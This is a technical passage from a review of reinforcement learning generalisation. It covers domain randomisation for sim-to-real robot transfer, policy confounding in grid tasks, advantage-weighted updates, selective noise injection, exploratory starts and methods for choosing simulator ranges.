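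The policies failed on the real robot when the motors were four times as stiff or the velocity estimate was removed, whether or not they had trained with randomised physics. Randomisation even reduced robustness in some simulated tests. Pacing policies without the velocity estimate could carry 18 extra kilograms on average when trained without randomisation but only 9 when trained with it, even though mass was one of the randomised quantities.

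Delay was the exception. Policies trained without delay failed when it exceeded 17 milliseconds, while a policy trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds could handle 32, both in simulation and on the robot. The robot's actual delay was below 4 milliseconds, so it didn't need the extra tolerance, but a robot with slower electronics would have.

Tan and colleagues also found that randomness could not make up for a poor simulator. Controllers trained in their basic simulator failed on the robot even when training included random pushes. They worked only after the researchers added an accurate model of the motors and of the delay between sensing and acting. In Peng and colleagues' arm trials, by contrast, randomisation did make up for a poorly calibrated simulator. These trials suggest that randomisation helps when it covers an important mismatch that remains after calibration, and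 that it can reduce performance when no such mismatch remains.

A policy trained without randomised physics may still be trained with noise. Xie and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the policy's actions throughout training, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 radians, and switched it off on the robot. The robot could recover from pushes and move sideways on command, although training had included neither. The researchers attribute the sideways movement to the varied states produced by the random actions. Their result shows that a robot can do without randomised physics, but it doesn't show that varied experience is unnecessary. A small amount of action noise isn't always enough. Peng and colleagues trained with action noise of 0.01 radians, and their policy without randomised physics failed in all ten real runs.

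### Covering real physics or dropping simulator quirks

Randomisation could improve transfer in two ways. It could train the policy on conditions close to the real ones, or it could make the simulator's quirks unreliable, so that the policy stops depending on them. Only the second involves a spurious feature. Peng and colleagues had both effects in mind, since they cite modelling errors as well as the tendency of learned policies to exploit a simulator's peculiarities.

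The friction experiment can't distinguish between two possible problems with training at a single friction value. The policy might push with the right force for that value but the wrong force for the real table, or it might rely on some detail of how the simulated puck slides that no real puck shares. Varying the friction would raise the success rate in both cases.

The delay experiment by Xie and colleagues mainly supports the first explanation, because practice with longer delays made the policy tolerate longer delays. The success of random forces is harder to explain this way. Pushing success rose from 19% to 81%, even though real arms don't experience independent random forces at every joint and the simulator's physical parameters stayed at their baseline values. The noise might have stopped the policy from relying on exact simulated movements. But the argument by Cha and colleagues also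 allows that the real mismatch in mass and friction acted like an unknown extra force at each moment, which the random forces covered.

Tan and colleagues came closest to testing particular features. They compared controllers that observed only the body's tilt and its rate of change (four numbers) with controllers that also observed eight motor angles. The extra observations improved performance in simulation but worsened it on the robot, with or without randomisation. The controllers may have used the motor angles in ways that worked only in the simulator. Tan and colleagues offer a related explanation, that with more inputs the robot is less likely to produce a combination the controller met in training. Unfamiliar inputs can make a controller fail even if it didn't rely on spurious features.

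A history of past observations adds even more inputs, which might also explain why the recurrent reaching policies worked so well in simulation but so badly on the arm.

A more direct test, similar to the colour swap in the T-Maze, would be to record observations from the real robot, replace only the motor angles with simulated ones, and measure how much the controller's actions change. None of these trials included such a test. The clearest hardware evidence of a policy exploiting a quirk is still the old Khepera controller, whose developers could see that it relied on turning exactly ninety degrees.

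The same problem arises with images. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Models trained on unvaried simulated scenes transferred poorly. Varying the camera's position and the table's height helped more than varying any other single factor, and varying everything, including backgrounds, lighting and clutter, gave the best results. When the camera and table are fixed, an object's place in the image reliably indicates where the arm should go, but moving either one makes it unreliable. This would explain why varying these two factors helped so much, though success rates alone can't confirm it.

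### Large robot models that replay familiar behaviour

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked at what such models do when they fail. The models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T-N1.7, learned these tasks by imitating demonstrations rather than by trial and error, so the correlations in their training data came from how people collected the demonstrations, not from policy confounding.

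Such models can exceed 90% success on tasks like those in training, and they tolerate reworded instructions and changes in appearance, which leave the familiar movement correct. Chen and colleagues also made changes that usually required a different movement, such as swapping two objects or naming a new target. In 381 simulated tests of this kind, $\pi_{0.5}$ followed a familiar behaviour in 69%, carrying out the original task, another task from its training data or a mixture of the two. It met the new requirement at least approximately in 27% and moved incoherently in 4%. GR00T-N1.7 followed familiar behaviour in 73% of the same tests.

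The models used vision to guide the arm but not to choose which object to pick up. When the researchers moved a target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it, so the models weren't simply replaying recorded movements. When the researchers swapped two objects, the arm often went to whichever object was now in the familiar place. In all nine tests that combined a swap with a shift, the arm tracked the shifted object in the familiar place instead of the object named in the instruction.

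In the demonstrations, each instruction usually came with only one kind of movement, so the instruction alone was enough to choose it, just as location alone was enough in the T-Maze. More demonstrations of the same kind did not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from a quarter of the original set to the full set, success on the changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the familiar ones.

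They then tested a remedy on a real UR5e arm, with the number of demonstrations fixed at 400. One model trained on demonstrations from a single layout of objects. Two others trained on four layouts in which the same instruction required different reaching movements, and one of these two also processed matching demonstrations from different layouts together in each update.

| Training | Familiar positions | New positions |
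|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Four layouts | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Four layouts, matched in each update | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the improvement came from what they contained. The small drop on familiar positions could be due to chance. Random starting cells would have a similar effect in Key2Door.

Adding variety can also create a new shortcut. He and Xu report Xing and colleagues' (2025) finding that combining narrow, dissimilar robot datasets can lead a policy to learn features that only identify the dataset. The variation has to break the correlation between the misleading feature and the task, as it did when the UR5e demonstrations paired one instruction with several layouts.

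The agent must also be able to tell which case it is in. In one set of simulated tasks, Chen and colleagues first created new training scenes by mirroring the old ones from front to back. This changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the camera image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%, because scenes the model could hardly tell apart now required different movements. Mirroring the scenes from left to right, or shifting them as well, made the difference visible and restored performance on the original tasks.

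## Experiments on widening experience without changing the task

Mirrored robot scenes, noise near a cliff and very wide physics ranges can all widen an agent's experience in ways that interfere with the original task. Some methods avoid this. Q-learning can explore at random and still learn the policy that is optimal without noise, and a designer can reduce the noise during training. Other methods change how much each experience counts, confine the noise to part of the update, start episodes in unusual places, or choose the simulators more carefully.

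### Training on advantages

Policy-gradient methods adjust a network in proportion to how well its actions turned out:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[w(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

The weight $w(s,a)$ can be the Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. More often it is the advantage, $Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from that state. Because $V^\pi(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, so both versions have the same optimum. It is usually subtracted to make individual updates less erratic.

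Suau argues that the subtraction also counteracts policy confounding. Suppose the network keeps only a representation $\Phi(s)$, such as the agent's location. The measured return still depends on the true state, because it comes from what actually happened next. The value estimate can only be an average over the states that the network can't tell apart, so the advantage becomes

$$A^\pi_\Phi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(\Phi(s)).$$

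Let $P$ be the probability $P^\pi(s,a\mid\Phi(s))$ of this state and action among all the pairs that share the representation, and let $\tilde Q$ be the average Q-value of the other pairs. Then $V^\pi(\Phi(s))=P\,Q^\pi(s,a)+(1-P)\,\tilde Q$, and substituting this gives Suau's theorem:

$$A^\pi_\Phi(s,a)=(1-P)\left(Q^\pi(s,a)-\tilde Q\right)$$

The factor $1-P$ is close to 1 for a rare pair and close to 0 for a very common one, so common experience has less influence on each update, while rare experience keeps nearly all of its influence.

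Suau illustrates this with cell 6 of Key2Door, the last cell before the door, for a network that sees only the location.

| Chance of taking the better action | Right with the key: Q-value | Right with the key: advantage | Right without the key: Q-value | Right without the key: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

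Under the random policy in the top row, the average value at cell 6 is 0.695, because the agent usually has the key. Moving right without the key earns nothing, so its advantage is −0.695. The agent lacks the key on 16.8% of visits and moves right on half of those, so $P=0.084$. The other pairs have an average Q-value of about 0.758, so the theorem gives the same advantage, $0.916\times(0-0.758)\approx-0.69$.

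With Q-values as weights, moving right without the key has a weight of zero, so the mistake has no effect on the network. Each successful move right has a weight of 1 and makes moving right at cell 6 more likely, whether or not the agent has the key. With advantages as weights, the mistake has a large negative weight, and the network can fit both kinds of sample only by taking the key into account.

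Late in training, the small weight on routine samples probably matters more than the large weight on mistakes, because hardly any batches contain mistakes. By then, the routine action of moving right has a weight of only 0.006, so training on it does little to overwrite what the network learned earlier.

### Results, and the effect of normalisation

Suau trained agents on Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, using ten random seeds. With both algorithms, agents trained on advantages did well in the original grids and in the variants that forced them off their usual paths. Agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the variants.

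In the T-Maze, the advantage-trained agents responded to the colour throughout the maze and kept using a variety of routes, whereas the agents trained on Q-values settled on one path for each colour. This difference in routes makes it harder to tell whether training on the advantage preserved the memory of the colour directly, or kept the routes varied enough that location never became a reliable substitute for it.

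The PPO agents in the earlier experiments by Suau and colleagues also trained on advantages, yet they learned the shortcuts. Suau attributes this to the way most PPO implementations normalise the advantages in each batch, usually by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In an invented batch of 32 samples from cell 6, all with the key and all from the agent in the bottom row of the table, the agent moves right 29 times, each with an advantage of 0.006, and left three times, each with an advantage of −0.044. Normalisation turns these advantages into about 0.3 and −3.1, so each routine move right affects the network about fifty times as much as it would without normalisation.

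Almost no batch contains a move without the key. Such a move would still stand out in a batch that contained one, but normalisation scales the advantages in the other, uninformative batches up to the same overall size. Suau tested this explanation by training PPO with and without normalisation. In Key2Door, the agents trained with normalised advantages failed in the variant.

Larger batches are another way to include rare cases alongside common ones. They helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze.

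Suau acknowledges limits to the theorem. It assumes discrete states and actions, and it needs Q-values that reflect the full state, as they do when they come at least partly from measured returns. The formula no longer holds if the network estimating the Q-values also ignores the key. Training on advantages also doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the true causes. The results come from three small grids, so they don't show whether the method would work with camera images or complex robots.

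### Noise in only part of the update

Designers can also add noise inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units, discourages a network from depending on a few details of its input. In supervised learning, this affects only the network's predictions. In reinforcement learning, the same network chooses the actions, so a badly timed dropout can end an episode before the agent sees what would have come next. The noise also makes the value estimates and PPO's comparison of new and old action probabilities less reliable.

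Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, suspend the noise where it does this damage. The agent gathers data with a noise-free version of its policy, $\bar\pi$, and the value network also runs without noise. The policy update then combines two gradients computed from the same data:

$$\lambda\,G(\bar\pi)+(1-\lambda)\,G(\pi)$$

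$G(\bar\pi)$ is the gradient for the noise-free policy and $G(\pi)$ is the gradient for the noisy one. Near a cliff, this injected noise would never push the agent over the edge, so it would give the agent little reason to take a detour. (The agent still samples from its own action probabilities, so it can slip for that reason.)

Igl and colleagues combined this method with an information bottleneck, which penalises the network for passing on information about its input. They tested it on grids of one to three connected rooms, with a new layout each episode. The combination solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room ones. The other fully trained agents solved under 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. In single rooms, selective injection slightly reduced performance.

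The choice of noise also mattered on CoinRun. All the agents trained on 500 levels with an L2 penalty and data augmentation. Adding dropout lowered their scores on new levels, and selective injection recovered only part of the loss. With the information bottleneck, selective injection raised scores above those of agents without any added noise. The best evidence is therefore for combining selective injection with the bottleneck, but the bottleneck's penalty changes the training objective.

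Selective injection doesn't make the agent's trajectories more varied and, if anything, removes some of the variety that a noisy policy would have produced. It may encourage a network to use better features of the data it has, but it can't add trajectories in which the agent reaches the end of the Key2Door corridor without the key.

In *Dropout's Dream Land*, Wellmer and Kwok (2021) apply dropout to the simulator, a neural network trained on recordings of the real task. Switching off different units produces slightly different versions of the simulator. They found that the simulator has to train with dropout as well. Adding dropout only afterwards can alter the task itself.

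### Exploring before the episode starts

Another way to reach unusual states is to have the agent explore before it starts the task. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, call their version Explore-Go. Each training episode begins with a random number of exploration steps that ignore the task's reward. The agent then treats its current state as the start of a normal episode and learns only from what happens next. Because that data comes from its current policy, the method works with PPO as well as DQN.

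One demonstration of the idea uses a small cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. Each of the four training versions has a different background colour and starting arm, so the colour perfectly predicts the correct move if the agent always goes straight to the goal. Starting from other arms as well breaks this correlation. Ordinary PPO agents solved all four training versions but failed when the background was white, where agents trained with Explore-Go did much better.

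A larger test used Four Rooms, a grid in which the positions of the doorways, the goal and the agent vary. The agents trained on 200 versions and were then tested on 200 others with new combinations of goal and doorways. Explore-Go improved both DQN and PPO on the new versions, even though the comparison counted its exploration steps as training steps. PPO did somewhat worse on the training versions with Explore-Go. In a first-person maze built on the game Doom, Explore-Go also improved results on new versions without lowering performance in training.

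Weltevrede and colleagues tried making DQN explore more throughout training, first with a stronger exploration bonus and separately by running parallel copies of the agent with different bonuses. With either change, DQN visited more of the environment than it did with Explore-Go, but it generalised less well and its value estimates were less accurate.

The researchers suggest this is because DQN estimates the value of a move partly from its estimate for the next state. If the agent reaches a state only once while exploring and then moves elsewhere, it may never see what its own policy would achieve from there. Explore-Go lets the policy continue from the unusual state and measures the result. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't fully separate the benefit of accurate values from that of varied states.

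### What a changed start could add in Key2Door

In Key2Door, a clumsy agent gains little by turning back for the key, and a skilled agent almost never reaches the door end without it. An exploratory start could solve both problems, because the agent would arrive there at random and then act skilfully.

Suppose each episode in Suau's corridor begins with zero to eight random moves from cell 2, with every length equally likely. Under the corridor's rules, these moves would leave the agent at cell 6 without the key in an estimated 2.4% of episodes, or about 1 in 42, compared with about 1 in 10,000 attempts for a skilled agent under 20% action noise. The 2.4% rate would stay the same as the agent improved, because the trained policy does not control the random moves.

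That should be enough to make the shortcut unattractive, but this is an inference because Weltevrede and colleagues tested their method on other tasks. The estimate also assumes that the agent can see whether it has the key, as it can in Suau's version.

Explore-Go would need to be modified for the T-Maze. It clears the agent's memory after the exploration phase, so an agent placed halfway through the maze would no longer know which colour it had seen. The agent could only guess the right goal, and training on such episodes would not teach it to remember. The designer would have to keep the colour signal in the agent's history.

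When the agent observes everything it needs, changing the starting states doesn't change the optimal policy. The best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so a policy that is optimal from every state is optimal for any mix of starting states. A small network might still lose some performance on ordinary episodes to do better on unusual ones. Exploration can also end in a state from which no policy can recover, and these episodes waste training time.

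### Searching for useful simulators

Varied starts help the agent within one environment. The designer has to vary the simulator to cover differences between environments. Several methods choose the simulator's settings during training instead of drawing them uniformly from a fixed range.

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, train a second set of policies to propose simulator settings, rewarding them when the agent's behaviour differs noticeably from its behaviour in a reference simulator. In a moon-landing game, the researchers varied the main engine's strength between 8 and 20. Weak engines made landing harder, and agents trained in the default simulator or on uniformly drawn strengths failed at the lowest values. Agents trained with active randomisation did nearly as well as one trained on a hand-picked range of 8 to 11.

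Different behaviour doesn't always indicate a useful simulator. When Mehta and colleagues extended the range of engine strengths down to 6, the method concentrated on engines too weak for any agent to land safely, and the agent learned bad behaviour. The regret measure that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used would avoid this problem where designers can estimate regret, because a crash produces little or no regret if even the best policy must crash.

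On real robot arms, active randomisation did at least as well as uniform randomisation, with less variation between runs. But it changes the original objective, because sampling difficult simulators more often gives them more weight in the average return. A policy without memory may therefore do worse in the easier ones.

### Widening the ranges gradually

OpenAI introduced automatic domain randomisation in 2019 while training a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The method starts with almost no variation, regularly tests the agent at the edge of one parameter's range, and extends that range if the agent does well enough. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a widely used framework for simulating robots, includes the method, so it is now easy to adopt. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simpler schedule that starts widening every range once the agent's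 success rate is high enough.

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, widen all the ranges together. If $\nu$ is the distribution of simulator settings and $\mathcal H(\nu)$ is its entropy, a measure of its spread, their method solves

$$\max_{\pi,\nu}\ \mathcal H(\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{success})\ge\alpha.$$

The experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$, so the method can keep widening the distribution as long as the agent succeeds in at least half of its episodes. If success falls below that level, the method narrows the distribution again.

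One study compared several methods on a robot arm that pushes a box with an unknown centre of mass, and randomised 17 parameters. The simulated tests drew settings from the full ranges.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success in 30 real runs |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed simulator | 15% | 13% |
| Full ranges from the start | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic randomisation | 30% | 27% |
| Distribution fitted to a reference range | 38% | 47% |
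| Widening limited by success | 67% | 60% |

The agents that trained on the full ranges from the start never learned the task. They failed in simulation as well, so conservative behaviour can't explain their failure. Gradual widening gave the other agents a chance to learn before the physics became too varied. The difference between 47% and 60% on the real arm is only four runs and could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 0% and 60% is too large for that.

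The definition of success also determines how much performance the agent can give up. On a simulated hopping robot, Tiboni and colleagues counted an episode as a success if its return exceeded 1,400, 1,600 or 1,800. Lower thresholds allowed more varied physics but reduced the typical return. A designer can use the threshold to limit conservative behaviour, but the limit applies to the whole mixture of simulators and does not guarantee performance in the nominal one.

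The success limit also does not ensure that the agent drops a spurious feature. An agent whose shortcut fails in one simulator out of ten can succeed 90% of the time, well above the 50% requirement. Gradual widening may even let a habit form while the ranges are narrow, and Suau and colleagues warn that early habits may prevent the policy from improving further. *Physical AI* recommends reporting results for separate groups of conditions as well as the average, which would make such failures easier to see.

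### Newer methods for choosing ranges

Automatic randomisation normally starts at the centre of the ranges and treats each parameter separately. That works badly if the centre is too difficult or if the parameters interact, for example if a heavy object is manageable only with high friction. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, train a neural network to learn a distribution of any shape. They reward it for variety and for settings the agent can handle, and penalise sudden changes to the distribution. In all their simulated tasks, the agent reached the required score over at least as much of the full range as with any of the earlier methods, though training was occasionally unstable.

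*HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) widens the range of physical conditions for a simulated four-legged robot in small steps. A step succeeds only if the robot stays up and follows commands under the new conditions without doing much worse under those it had already mastered. Otherwise, the method restores the saved policy and tries a different or smaller change. An attempt to widen the range of motor properties failed after about 4,500 training iterations, but the agent later mastered a considerably wider range than before.

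The hardest test changed seven groups of properties at once, beyond realistic limits. Policies trained on four selected groups succeeded 36.8% of the time, compared with 28.1% for policies trained on all seven and 14.7% for an earlier adaptive method. The policies trained on all seven did better when only ground contact, inertia or the starting state changed. Bai and colleagues suggest that too many kinds of variation leave fewer useful examples of the difficult combinations. The check against earlier performance limits the loss at each step, but small losses could still add up.

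### Fitting the ranges to reality

If recordings from the real robot are available, the designer can narrow the ranges around settings that reproduce them. *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (2025) takes this approach for a robot that handles flexible, rope-like objects. Narrowing the ranges produces a policy specialised for one real setting, whereas methods that widen them aim for a policy that works across many. It also moves the training target towards the best policy for the real system, which is usually what the designer wants even if it differs from the best policy for the nominal simulator.

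Fitted ranges helped Fujinami and colleagues stabilise simulated linear systems with less data, but fitting can take a lot of computation on more complex systems. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) notes that many methods need many repeated simulations and that perfect calibration is still unattainable. A fitted simulator can also preserve a spurious correlation if the recordings contain only the robot's usual behaviour.

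No choice of randomisation ranges can help if the agent's objective leaves out something important. *SPiDR* gives an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real system, but the action with the highest return breaks a safety limit in reality. Ordinary domain randomisation selects that action whatever mixture of simulators the designer chooses, so the agent learns the safe action only if the designer changes the objective.

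| Method | What it varies | Effect on the optimum | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on advantages | Weight of each sample | None on average | PPO and REINFORCE agents coped with forced detours in three small grids |
| Selective noise injection | Noise inside the network during part of the policy update | Small, though the bottleneck adds a penalty | 43% of two-room and 21% of three-room layouts solved, in combination with the bottleneck |
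| Exploratory starts | State in which each episode begins | None if the agent observes enough and the network can represent the best policy | Better results in new versions of Four Rooms than with more exploration throughout |
| Active randomisation | How often each simulator appears | Shifts towards simulators in which the agent behaves differently | Nearly matched a hand-picked range in a landing game with weak engines |
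| Gradual widening | Width of the ranges during training | Can become conservative, within limits set by the success criterion | 60% success on a real arm, against 0% with full ranges from the start |
| Fitted ranges | Settings consistent with real recordings | Moves towards the optimum for the real system | Stable control after fewer experiments in simulated linear systems |
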